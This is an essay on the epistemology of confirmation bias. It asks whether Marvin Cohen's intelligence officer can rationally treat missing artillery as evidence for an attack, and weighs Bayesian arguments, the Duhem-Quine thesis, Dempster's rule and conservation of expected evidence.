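# Is it rational to read disconfirming evidence as confirming?

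## The question and the probability it needs

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Psychologists usually treat it as an error. In its most striking form, a person sees evidence that seems to count against a belief and becomes more confident in it. Whether that must be irrational is a question for epistemology, the theory of what people ought to believe, as much as for psychology. Both sides of the debate argue in terms of probability.

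The decision researcher Marvin Cohen gives an example from military intelligence in *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning* (1989). An intelligence officer believes that the enemy plans to attack in a certain sector (S). Radar has picked up trucks moving toward the front there, which the officer reads as increased supply traffic (A). An attacking army would normally bring up artillery next (B) and then try to break through. The officer looks for artillery and sees none. Should the officer still expect the breakthrough? S is the central hypothesis, meaning the belief that the observation tests.

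The officer has roughly four options. The first is to lower confidence in S by as much as missing guns would have seemed to warrant before anyone looked. The second is to *discount* the absence and lower confidence only a little, perhaps because the sensors have been poor all week. The third is to treat the absence as neutral and leave confidence unchanged. The fourth is to *reverse* it and become more confident of the attack, thinking that an enemy who hides its guns this well must have a reason.

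The dispute is sharpest over reversal. Discounting and neutrality are defensible, because a poor sensor deserves less weight and a useless one deserves none. People probably overdo both. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) describes motivated reasoners as assigning lower reliability to disconfirming information, so that it moves them less. But doubt about a sensor can at most reduce an observation's weight against S to zero, and counting the observation as evidence for S requires some further belief.

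*An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* gives a finer classification of eight responses, from ignoring the data, through holding them in abeyance or reinterpreting them, to accepting them and changing theories. The type of response doesn't settle how a person's confidence changes, since someone who reinterprets an observation may decide that it counts for less or that it supports the other side.

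### Which kind of confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the experiments, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson (1998) defined the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". This covers several habits, including biased search, which concerns the evidence people gather. In a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960, people had to discover the rule behind a triplet of numbers such as 2-4-6 by proposing other triplets. Those who guessed "successive even numbers" typically proposed more successive even numbers. These all fitted the real rule, so they never found out that it was broader (any increasing numbers, for example).

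Bias can also enter later, when people recall the evidence. Nickerson describes work by Deanna Kuhn in which people who were asked to recall their theories and the evidence they had seen tended to remember the two as agreeing more closely than they had.

In biased interpretation, a person already has the evidence and has to decide what it means. John Darley and Paget Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed she came from a high socioeconomic background rated her abilities above grade level, while the group that believed she came from a low one rated them below. Interpretation is also the issue in the officer's case, since the officer has already looked for the guns and nobody suspects the officer of forgetting the result.

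Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" mainly for selectivity that people are unaware of, unlike an attorney's deliberate case-building, and reports that it appears even when people have no stake in the answer. He also takes the term to connote an "inappropriate bolstering" of beliefs. Read strictly, that makes confirmation bias irrational by definition, since nothing inappropriate can be rational. However, *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) holds that the interpretive bias Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in a well-known 1979 experiment is consistent with standard probabilistic updating, and hence not irrational. Keeping the question open requires using "confirmation bias" for the behaviour alone and asking separately whether the behaviour is a mistake.

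*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) distinguishes confirmatory updating from the confirmatory reading of mixed evidence, in which a person receives one item on each side and takes the pair to favour one side. The two are not equivalent when people only partly trust their evidence. The officer also has a mixed pair, trucks that favour an attack and missing guns that count against it. It would be unremarkable if the officer ended up more confident of an attack than before the trucks appeared, because the trucks may outweigh the missing guns. Reversal means that the officer ends up more confident than after seeing the trucks alone.

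### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability that a person gives a hypothesis before taking an observation into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3. For a hypothesis H and an observation E:

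$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, and the first term on the right is the prior odds. The last term is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses "confirm" to mean raising a hypothesis's probability. An observation does this exactly when the ratio is above 1. It disconfirms the hypothesis when the ratio is below 1 and is irrelevant when the ratio is 1. Confirming a hypothesis in this sense can fall far short of proving it. Whether an observation confirms a hypothesis also depends on the person, because the probabilities in the formula are that person's degrees of belief.

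Medical tests are a convenient example because researchers have tried to measure the probabilities. In *Interpreting a covid-19 test result* (2020), Watson, Whiting and Brush consider a swab test that detects 70% of infected people and gives a negative result for 95% of uninfected people. The probability of a negative result is therefore 0.30 if the patient is infected and 0.95 if not, so the likelihood ratio for infection is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. They give one fictitious patient, a woman of 73 with chronic lung disease and sudden shortness of breath, a prior probability of infection of 50%, or odds of 1. After a negative swab, her odds are 0.32 and her probability of infection is 0.32/1.32, or 24%.

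Watson and colleagues also consider a London doctor with a cough and fever. With a prior of 90%, or odds of 9, the same negative result gives odds of about 2.8 and a posterior of 74%. He should still think he probably has covid-19, and they advise him to isolate. So keeping a belief despite contrary evidence is not in itself a sign of bias. A posterior that stayed the same or rose would be suspicious.

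The ratio also depends on where the sample was taken. Watson and colleagues cite a study of 205 patients in which the test's detection rate was 93% for fluid washed from the lungs, 63% for nasal swabs and only 32% for throat swabs. If the woman's sample came from her throat, and the test still gives a negative result for 95% of uninfected people, the ratio is 0.68/0.95, about 0.72, and her probability of infection falls only to 42%. Bell, Stanaway and colleagues (2021), in *How to use imperfect tests for COVID‐19 (SARS‐CoV‐2)*, calculated a ratio of 0.41 for a negative result from a study of 1,014 patients in Wuhan, but they had to assume which of the patients with negative swabs and suspicious chest scans really had the disease.

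With the woman's prior of 50%, the four responses look like this:

| Response to the negative swab | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence in full | 0.32 | 24% |
| Discount (treat it as a throat swab) | 0.72 | 42% |
| Treat as neutral | 1 | 50% |
| Reverse | above 1 | above 50% |

Reversal is harder to achieve than the table suggests. Suppose the swab misses every infected patient. A negative result then has a probability of 1 if she has the infection and 0.95 if she does not, so the likelihood ratio is 1.05 and the posterior is just over 51%. Missed infections cannot raise the posterior above this, because healthy people nearly always test negative too. A large reversal requires an observation that would be improbable if the hypothesis were false.

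According to Nickerson, people tend to consider only how probable an observation is if their hypothesis is true, and neglect how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In experiments with bags of coloured beads, drawing a bead could make people more confident in a hypothesis about the bag even when that colour was equally probable under the alternative, so that the ratio of the two probabilities was exactly 1. An officer who sees no artillery and asks only whether an attacker could hide it makes the same mistake, because an army with no plan to attack will usually not bring up guns at all.

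Under the formula, confidence can end up higher in one other way, if the prior odds change as well. The officer might decide on reflection that the trucks were better evidence than they had seemed, and so start from higher prior odds, as Cohen does in his own figures for the case. Much of the disagreement is over whether one may raise the prior odds after seeing the result.

### The Duhem-Quine thesis

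The difference between a throat swab and a lung sample illustrates what philosophers of science call the Duhem-Quine thesis, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with *auxiliary assumptions*, such as beliefs about the instruments and the surrounding conditions. If H and assumptions K₁, K₂ and K₃ together imply an observation that fails to appear, then at least one of the four is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

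Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to guess where the trouble is from symptoms of the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. His best-known example is the theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Newton's version implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment showed the reverse. Duhem thought the experiment refuted the system of propositions behind the prediction as a whole, and that physicists could have kept the projectiles, if they had wanted to, by changing their assumptions about the forces acting on them. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge.

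Sometimes an auxiliary assumption really is at fault. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers then tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by postulating a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares the two episodes, and the reasoning in them is hard to tell apart even though only one of the planets existed.

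The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that defenders of the thesis had shown only that one *can* always save a hypothesis, and had given no convincing argument that doing so is always reasonable. Duhem did not think it was always reasonable. He left the choice to the physicist's "good sense", and warned that vanity makes physicists too indulgent toward their own systems. He thought the physicist Biot, who had patched up the projectile theory for years, was right to drop it after Foucault's experiment, although logic did not force him to. But as the philosopher Milena Ivanova notes, Duhem gave no rule for when to be conservative and when to be radical. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a difficulty for Laudan, which is that on Quine's picture the principles of good reasoning are themselves beliefs, as open to revision as the rest. That may be so, but it does not help the officer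 choose between hidden guns and no attack.

Cohen's auxiliaries for the missing artillery are these:

- The trucks may be civilian traffic, or the apparent increase may be a statistical accident.
- The supplies may be going to a worn-down defensive unit.
- The enemy may plan to omit the opening barrage for the sake of surprise, or may have no artillery available and in working order.
- Weather, foliage or camouflage may hide guns that are in fact there.

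Not all of these explanations help an officer who wants to keep S. If the trucks are civilian or the supplies are for defence, that removes the conflict by removing the reason to expect an attack. Surprise and camouflage do protect S. A shortage of guns would explain their absence but might also make an attack less likely. Because the officer's expectation was only probable, nothing in the set has to be false; the guns may just be late.

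To *explain away* a contrary observation is to adopt or drop an auxiliary so that the observation is no longer strong evidence against S. Assuming that the guns are camouflaged, for instance, makes it more probable that the officer would see none if an attack were coming. This raises the numerator of the likelihood ratio and moves the ratio toward 1, but whether it exceeds 1 depends on the denominator.

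Cohen claims that people may properly revise such assumptions when evidence conflicts, so someone whose probabilities are consistent at each moment can read an apparently disconfirming observation as confirming without being irrational. The opposing claim is that the probabilities a person held before looking already determine what each result would mean. On this view, someone who then counts a contrary result as support breaks the rules of probability, including a theorem called conservation of expected evidence.

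## The argument that assumptions may be revised

Cohen's defence of the officer starts from the more general question of what to do when two lines of evidence conflict. As with a failed prediction, at least one of the beliefs behind them must be false if all are taken to be certain, but all may be true if they are only probable. Cohen accepts this, but he doubts that being only 99% sure of each belief excuses a reasoner from re-examining them.

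### Stochastic and epistemic responses

He calls the two ways of responding *stochastic* and *epistemic*. Someone who responds stochastically treats the conflict as noise that any imperfect measurement sometimes produces. They keep their beliefs about each piece of evidence and combine the pieces with a formula such as Bayes' rule. Someone who responds epistemically takes the conflict as a sign that one of those beliefs is wrong and tries to correct it. In the missing artillery example, the officer could respond stochastically by weighing the absent guns against the trucks at the values assigned beforehand, or epistemically by asking whether the guns are camouflaged.

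Cohen's main example against purely stochastic methods comes from an earlier paper, *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (1986), and follows one by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two analysts, both apparently very reliable, try to identify an object. Analyst A has photographs and gives 99% support to a field and 1% to a forest. Analyst B has reports from informants and gives 99% support to a building and 1% to a forest. The combination rule multiplies the two analysts' support for each hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. The field and the building each get 0.99 × 0, so the forest's 0.01 × 0.01 is the only product above zero. After rescaling, the forest has 100% of the support, although both analysts thought it very unlikely.

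The rule is Dempster's rule, part of the statistician Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if one reads the analysts' numbers as likelihoods. In Zadeh's original version, which *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* retells, the sources are two doctors. They disagree about whether a patient has meningitis or concussion, but agree that a brain tumour is improbable. Combining their opinions with the rule makes the tumour certain.

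Shafer replied, according to Cohen, that the answer is correct if both analysts are infallible. A has ruled out a building and B has ruled out a field, so only a forest is left. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) takes the same view of a similar case, and adds that if the experts can be wrong, an even split between their two favoured diagnoses may be more reasonable. On Shafer's account, anyone who finds the forest absurd must doubt the analysts, and should put that doubt into the numbers at the start by discounting each report. In his theory this means moving part of the report's support to "any of the three". Cohen works out two sets of discounts, and an ordinary average is useful for comparison:

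| Method | Field | Forest | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the reports as they stand | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Discount A by 1% and B by 2%, then multiply | 66% | 1% | 32% |
| Discount A by 29% and B by 30%, then multiply | 42% | 1% | 40% |
| Average the two reports | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |

(In the discounted rows, the remainder stays with "any of the three".)

Cohen dislikes how much the result depends on small choices. Doubting B by a single percentage point more than A makes a field twice as well supported as a building. His deeper complaint is that Shafer's theory requires people to judge an analyst's reliability as if they did not know what the analyst had reported. They therefore can't discount A and B more heavily for disagreeing, though people do this in ordinary life. In a chapter of Klein, Orasanu and colleagues' *Decision Making in Action* (1993), Cohen imagines parents who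 hear "mumps" from one doctor and "measles" from another. He thinks some would believe one of the doctors, others would look for a third or check the first two's credentials, and very few would settle for a probability of each. He cites no study of parents, but it is hard to disagree.

The example is weaker than it looks, though. Cohen describes stochastic methods as a kind of averaging, but an average would not have favoured the forest. The forest wins because the formula multiplies by zero. If each analyst had allowed one chance in a thousand that the other's favourite was right, taking it from the 99%, the forest would have ended up with about 5%. The formula also takes more account of conflict than Cohen suggests. With discounts of 1% and 2%, the chance that both analysts are reliable is 97% before their reports come in and about 0.3% after the formula combines them. The clash therefore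 counts as evidence that at least one analyst is unreliable. But the formula provides no way to revise the discounts themselves, and Cohen wants people to be free to do so.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects that freedom. It holds that discounts must rest on prior information about the sources, and that nobody should add them to repair a result once it looks wrong. Cohen's critics make much the same complaint about the officer.

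### The calculation

In 1989 Cohen gave the officer the following probabilities, after the trucks have appeared but before anyone looks for guns. The probability of an attack, S, is 0.9. If an attack is coming, the probability of seeing no artillery (not-B) is 0.2. If no attack is coming, it is 0.8. The officer then looks and sees none. By Bayes' rule:

$$P(S \mid \text{not-}B) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.69$$

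This is the stochastic response, and confidence in the attack falls from 90% to 69%.

But the officer may think again. Perhaps the enemy's artillery is not available, or the sensors would have missed it, in which case seeing none matters less than it had seemed to. The officer may also take another look at the trucks and become surer that they are not civilian traffic. Cohen supposes that after this reflection the officer puts the probability of S at 0.99, of not-B given S at 0.4, and of not-B given not-S at 0.6:

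$$P(S \mid \text{not-}B) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.4}{0.99 \times 0.4 + 0.01 \times 0.6} = 0.985$$

Cohen rounds this to 0.99 and concludes that "negative" evidence can raise a coherent Bayesian's confidence from 0.9 to 0.99.

*Coherence* here means that a person's probabilities at one time obey the laws of probability. Both sets of probabilities are coherent. The first divides the officer's belief among four possibilities: an attack with guns in view (72%), an attack with none in view (18%), no attack but guns in view (2%), and neither (8%). These add up to 100%, and the probability of an attack if no guns are in view is 18% out of 26%, or 69%. The second set assigns the same possibilities 59.4%, 39.6%, 0.4% and 0.6%, which also add up to 100%. An officer who kept the first set but claimed that an attack was 95% probable if no guns appeared would be incoherent.

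Cohen holds that the laws of probability allow a person to move from the first set to the second. In his view, Bayes' rule only constrains beliefs that somebody holds together, though people often mistake it for a law about how beliefs must change. He gives two reasons. First, people often have no probabilities for the evidence until it arrives. An officer who had never considered how often attackers hide their guns has no earlier figure to stick to. Second, a standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a person who breaks them can be led into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Citing the philosopher Paul Horwich, Cohen claims that even someone who assigned probabilities in advance can reassess them later and still avoid a Dutch book.

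He rejects *conditionalization*, the rule that after seeing no guns the officer's new probability for S should equal the old probability for S given no guns, namely 0.69. He doesn't claim that 0.69 is wrong. He thinks that when the result of a calculation clashes with a person's direct judgment, the person may restore consistency either by accepting the result or by changing the figures that went into it. In his 1993 chapters, he points out that decision analysts work this way with their clients. They build a model, compare its answer with what the client thinks, and often revise the model.

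### Where the increase comes from

Cohen's arithmetic is right, but it does not show that the missing guns support an attack. In his second set, the likelihood ratio for seeing no guns is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which is below 1, so the observation still lowers the probability of S, from 0.99 to 0.985. An officer who had reconsidered the trucks but never looked for guns would have been slightly more confident in S than one who had also looked and found none.

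Changing the figures one group at a time makes this clearer:

| Assessment | S after the trucks | No guns if S | No guns if not-S | Ratio | S after seeing no guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's first | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.692 |
| Cohen's second | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.985 |
| New likelihoods only | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.857 |
| New view of the trucks only | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.961 |
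| A ratio above 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.931 |

If the officer revises only the assumptions about the guns, confidence still falls, from 90% to 86%, so this revision only discounts the missing guns. If the officer revises only the assumptions about the trucks, confidence rises to 96%, even though the missing guns count as heavily as they did at first. The entire rise above 90% therefore comes from the trucks.

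That reassessment also has to be large. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 means going from odds of 9 to odds of 99, so the trucks have to become eleven times as strong as evidence. Suppose the officer thought an attack as likely as not before the trucks appeared, and that an attack would bring such traffic 90% of the time. The probability of seeing the traffic without an attack was then 10%, and it now has to be about 0.9%. Cohen mentions only becoming surer that the radar blips are not civilian vehicles. It is hard to see how the missing guns could help with that, because an empty gun line is what one would expect if the trucks were civilian. The missing guns may *prompt* the officer to think about the trucks again, which is presumably why Cohen writes "trigger", but something else has to make the trucks stronger evidence.

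The new likelihoods are also a problem, because Cohen's reasons for them support only one of the two changes. Cohen suggests that artillery might be unavailable or might escape detection. Either would make the officer more likely to see no guns if there is an attack, which would explain raising that likelihood from 0.2 to 0.4. But either would also make the officer more likely to see no guns if there is no attack, and Cohen lowers that likelihood from 0.8 to 0.6. Suppose the sensors pick up a quarter fewer guns than the officer had assumed, whether or not there is an attack. The two likelihoods become 0.4 and 0.85, the ratio is 0.47, and an officer who was 90% confident of an attack ends at 81%. To justify 0.6, the officer would need some reason to expect visible guns without an attack, such as a habit of moving artillery around for exercises, and Cohen doesn't give one.

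A true reversal, which needs a likelihood ratio above 1, is also possible. Suppose the enemy normally leaves some guns in plain view in this sector and conceals them only before an offensive. Seeing none is then more probable if an attack is coming than if it isn't. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, confidence in an attack rises from 90% to 93%, and an officer who knew this about the enemy would be right to become more confident. Cohen is therefore right that a person can rationally adopt assumptions under which an apparently disconfirming observation confirms. His own figures illustrate a different case, in which a person takes a piece of evidence as contrary but still becomes more confident by revising an opinion about earlier evidence.

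### Assumptions and firm beliefs

So far the officer seems free to pick any numbers. Cohen's 1993 account, in which he calls the behaviour "belief bias", does more to justify the change. He distinguishes between what people believe on the basis of knowledge and what they merely assume because they do not know enough. An officer may know from experience that attackers usually bring up guns but have almost no idea how often this enemy hides them, so the figure of 0.2 is partly a guess. Cohen argues that when people's knowledge does not fix a probability, they may assume any value within the range it allows, and may drop that assumption later if it causes problems.

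This is the best version of his argument because it explains how the officer can change 0.2 to 0.4 without contradicting anything the officer knew. Seeing no guns can prompt the officer to notice that 0.2 was a guess. This version also limits the argument, since an officer with good records of how often the sensors miss artillery isn't free to revise that figure for convenience.

Cohen uses the same idea to explain a well-known result by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They told people that 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and that a witness to a hit-and-run accident, who identifies cab colours correctly 80% of the time, said the cab was Blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was Blue is 41%, but most people answered about 80%, as if the proportions of cabs did not matter. When there was no witness, people did use the proportions. Cohen argues that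 people had assumed the city-wide proportions were a fair guide to which company causes such accidents, because they had nothing better to go on. When the witness's report went against the proportions, they gave up that assumption. He considers this a reasonable change in assumptions that involves "no inconsistency in beliefs".

That may be so, but nobody in the experiment learned anything that made the proportions less relevant, except that the proportions conflicted with the witness's report, and people could equally well have given up their trust in the witness. The distinction between assumptions and knowledge shows which beliefs people may revise, but not which of those to revise. The officer has the same difficulty. If the officer knows only that the probability of S after the trucks lies between 0.9 and 0.99, that of not-B given S between 0.2 and 0.4, and that of not-B given not-S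 between 0.6 and 0.8, then any final confidence from 69% to 98.5% is permissible. Cohen's two assessments are the ends of that range.

Cohen does have a good reply to anyone who thinks evidence should be judged entirely apart from existing beliefs. People decide how far to trust a source partly by whether it agrees with other sources and with what they already believe. Most people would doubt a stranger who reported an elephant in the next room, for example. They can't check every source directly against the facts, and they can't reconsider every belief whenever something surprising happens. Twenty beliefs that might each be true or false have over a million possible combinations. People have to hold some beliefs fixed while they examine others, and Cohen suggests that belief bias may result from this.

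Dan Simon and Stephen Read defend a similar view in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*. They attribute confirmation bias and several other biases to "coherence-based reasoning", in which people adjust their beliefs until the beliefs fit together. Coherence in this sense is looser than agreement with the laws of probability. Simon and Read regard the process as overwhelmingly adaptive, but think it can become biased when some of the beliefs involved are wrong or carry too much weight. The same seems true of the officer. Interpreting the missing guns in light of an expected attack is sensible if the expectation was well founded, but compounds the error if it was not.

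### Cold and hot modes

People differ in how readily they give up central beliefs, and Cohen describes these differences as a range of temperatures. In the "cold" mode, people keep the central hypothesis and adjust the assumptions around it. When the guns fail to appear, an officer in this mode concludes that they are camouflaged. Cohen compares this to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers fit odd results into an accepted theory. They may even adjust an experiment until it produces what the theory predicts, which Cohen considers perfectly reasonable.

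In the "hot" mode, people question their central beliefs. An officer in this mode would look for other reasons why the trucks, which had seemed to confirm an attack, might be there. This mode corresponds to Kuhn's revolutionary science. Cohen associates it with Newton, Einstein and Darwin, but also with "a rather large number of charlatans", among them Trofim Lysenko, whose mistaken theories of heredity damaged Soviet biology.

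The camouflage and the civilian trucks both explain the missing guns. Cohen considers every mode equally coherent, and he doesn't think being cool is always a fault. He suggests that people who keep producing alternative possibilities and never reach a conclusion may have an opposite "disconfirmation bias". By 1993 he was also warning of a "disbelief bias", the habit of abandoning a theory at the first sign of trouble, which would make it hard for scientists to find any regularities. These dangers are real, and an intelligence officer who dropped every forecast after one missing indicator would be useless. But if all the modes are equally coherent, coherence can't be what makes one of them right in a given case.

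In *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (1990), Kathryn Laskey tried to provide some guidance on when to revise assumptions. She keeps Bayesian probabilities but expects people to revise the model behind them when something happens that the model made unlikely. Like Cohen, she worries that people can cling to a plainly inadequate model. But she also shares his worry about the opposite mistake, since no model is quite right and there will always be some disconfirming evidence, so someone who changes models too readily will never act.

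A faulty model is hard to tell from bad luck, and the low probability of an outcome is not enough to distinguish them. If a weighted coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but even that has a probability of only 35%. Laskey therefore suggests dividing the probability of what happened by the probability one would have expected the outcome to have, averaged over all possible outcomes. A low ratio is a signal to start looking for a better model.

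In the officer's first assessment, the probability of seeing no guns was 0.26 and that of seeing some was 0.74. The expected probability of the outcome is therefore 0.26² + 0.74², or about 0.62. Her test divides 0.26 by 0.62, which gives 0.42, a mild surprise. The officer should have expected to see no guns about one time in four, so the result is poor evidence that the original assumptions were wrong. It would be better evidence if the officer had put the probability of seeing no guns at one in a thousand.

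Laskey recommends searching first for exceptions that were probable beforehand, that would change the conclusion most, or that are easy to check. An officer who followed this advice could not go straight to camouflage just because it preserves the forecast. The officer would also have to consider civilian traffic, quite possibly before camouflage.

### Manifest and latent meaning

Cohen also argues that a single probability captures too little of what a piece of evidence means to a person. The *manifest* meaning of an observation is its effect on a hypothesis under the person's current assumptions. Asking the person to bet could reveal it. The *latent* meaning is the observation's full potential effect on the person's reasoning, including what it would mean under other assumptions the person might adopt. For the officer, the manifest meaning of seeing no guns corresponds to a ratio of 0.25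 under the first assessment and 0.67 under the second. The latent meaning includes both, and the conditions under which the officer would switch assessments.

In an example from Cohen's 1993 discussion, one person gives a tennis player a 50% chance of winning because the two opponents are well known and evenly matched. Another gives the same 50% because they know nothing about either player. The bet doesn't reflect that the second person has far more assumptions to revise. One piece of news about either player might change that person's opinion a great deal.

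The distinction matters most when people choose what to investigate. Jonathan Baron and colleagues found in 1988 that people valued questions even when, according to a standard model of the value of information, the answers had little or no chance of changing their minds. Cohen replies that the model measures only manifest meaning. A result that a person would explain away today may still matter later, if they have to explain away so much that the favoured hypothesis becomes untenable.

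Just before this, he admits that it does seem irrational to spend effort collecting information when one already knows how one will interpret the results. An officer who would take visible guns as proof of an attack, and missing guns as proof of a well-hidden attack, has no reason to send out the reconnaissance plane. Latent meaning weakens this objection only if some result or series of results would eventually count as evidence against an attack. Even then, it doesn't help an officer who has to decide tonight, because the decision depends on how much the missing guns count now.

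### The more complex Bayesian model

A Bayesian could object that the officer's probabilities should already account for such revisions. If the guns might be camouflaged, the officer should give camouflage a probability in advance and then update by Bayes' rule. Cohen concedes that this is always possible with what he calls "clever Bayesian models", in which the weight of a piece of evidence depends on the other evidence or even on the person's own earlier judgments. Asked whether an ordinary system of probabilities could accomplish what epistemic revision does, he answers, "in principle, yes; in practice, no."

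His practical objection is that such a model needs too many judgments. With S and six auxiliary assumptions, each either true or false, there are 128 combinations, and the officer would need to know how likely the guns are to be missing under each. Evidence about the trucks may interact with evidence about the guns, which would require more judgments. If the order of two conflicting reports affects how people interpret them, the model has to allow for that too. Nobody has all this in mind before looking for artillery, and some of the possibilities occur to people only after they have seen the result.

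Cohen's other objection is that such a model would explain little even if somebody built it. With enough freedom to choose the structure and inputs, one can fit a Bayesian model to almost any behaviour, so producing one does not prove that the behaviour was rational. Cohen wants to know what is sensible about explaining away a contrary observation and what is not, and a model made to fit whatever the officer did cannot show this.

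The first objection has more force against expecting people to carry out the full calculation than against using the model as a standard. Laskey notes that many of the combinations can be ignored when one fact is irrelevant to another, which is how statisticians have long kept such models manageable. Cohen himself allows, when he defends people against charges of bias, that a complex model can justify people's judgments even if they don't use it, as long as they respond in roughly the right way to the factors it contains. By that standard, an officer who has never heard of Bayes' rule could still be wrong to grow more confident if a reasonable model of the situation showed that the missing guns counted heavily against an attack.

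The second objection applies to Cohen's own account as well. A person who may revise any uncertain assumption after any result can justify almost any final belief. The psychologist Michael Doherty, who wrote a critical chapter for the same 1993 book, complained that the approach Cohen and his fellow contributors favoured was "simply silent on what constitutes an error". This is a little unfair to Cohen, who says that people err when they explain away too much contrary evidence without letting their doubts add up, or when they accept evidence at face value that they should have questioned. But he doesn't say how much explaining away is too much, and people who are doing it will seldom think they have reached the limit.

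## The argument that it is an error

Bayesian critics of reversal give two answers to Doherty's question of what would count as an error. The first is treating both an observation and its absence as support for the same belief. The second is counting a belief twice, by using it to interpret the evidence and then using the interpreted evidence to strengthen it.

### An observation and its absence

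Suppose that H is a hypothesis and E is an observation that will either occur or not. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without E, so the law of total probability gives:

$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and } E) + P(H \text{ and not-}E)$$

The probability of H and E together is the probability of E times the probability of H given E. Rewriting both terms in this way gives:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not-}E)\,P(H \mid \text{not-}E)$$

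The right side of the equation is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome, so the expected posterior equals the prior. This is a case of the law of total expectation. The name *conservation of expected evidence* comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay of that title.

An average has to lie between the numbers that go into it. If seeing E would raise the probability of H, then failing to see E must lower it, as long as both outcomes are possible. The likelihoods lead to the same conclusion, since whatever makes guns more probable under an attack makes their absence less probable by the same amount. (Both outcomes can be neutral, if guns are equally probable either way.)

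The equation also fixes the relative sizes of the two changes. In Cohen's first assessment, the officer starts at 90% confidence and has a 74% chance of seeing guns, which would raise his confidence to 97.3%. Not seeing them would lower it to 69.2%. The possible fall is nearly three times as large as the possible rise because it is about a third as probable. In general, when people are confident of a theory and expect its predictions to come true, a successful prediction can raise their confidence only a little, while a failed one must lower it much more.

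Yudkowsky calls this a zero-sum game, because anyone who weakens the evidence on one side in advance also weakens it on the other. Suppose that before looking, the officer decides that guns are hard to spot and adopts Cohen's second pair of likelihoods, 0.4 and 0.6, while staying 90% confident of an attack. Seeing no guns would now lower the officer's confidence only to 86%, but seeing guns would raise it only to 93%, rather than to 97% as before.

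### Witch trials

In 1631, Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described reasoning that ignored this constraint. Accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because they believed witches try to seem virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison against her, explaining the calm as a witch's bold front. If she fled on hearing of the accusation, they took that as a sign of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from leaving.

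Any one of these inferences could be sound by itself. If witches existed and took more care over their reputations than other people, a good reputation would be some evidence of witchcraft. But a bad reputation would then have to be evidence of innocence, which no accuser would have accepted. A court could also consistently hold that terror and perfect calm both suggest guilt, provided that ordinary nervousness suggested innocence. The theorem only requires that some possible result count in the woman's favour, and none did in the trials Spee described.

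Yudkowsky points out that an observer of a single trial would hear only one branch of the argument. Spee had seen enough cases to know that the opposite behaviour led to the same verdict. The mistake is hard for both observers and accusers to notice because nobody has to use both branches on the same woman. According to Yudkowsky, this is why scientists write down their predictions before they run an experiment.

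### The officer's expected confidence

The same test applies to the artillery. Suppose that the officer holds Cohen's first assessment and would respond to visible guns in the ordinary way, ending up 97.3% confident. If no guns appear, however, the officer will think again and arrive at Cohen's reassessed figure of 98.5%. The expected posterior is:

$$0.74 \times 0.973 + 0.26 \times 0.985 = 0.976$$

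The officer is 90% confident now but expects to be about 97.6% confident once the reconnaissance plane is back, whatever it finds. If the officer thinks the later judgment will be well founded, the officer should already be 97.6% confident. But then seeing artillery would reduce that confidence to 97.3%, and hardly any officer would accept that guns moving up to the front are evidence against an attack.

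If the officer instead insists that 90% is right for now, they must expect to be misled. When no guns appear, the officer will be 98.5% sure of an attack, but by their own present figures one follows only 69% of the time. An officer who knew this would do better not to send the plane.

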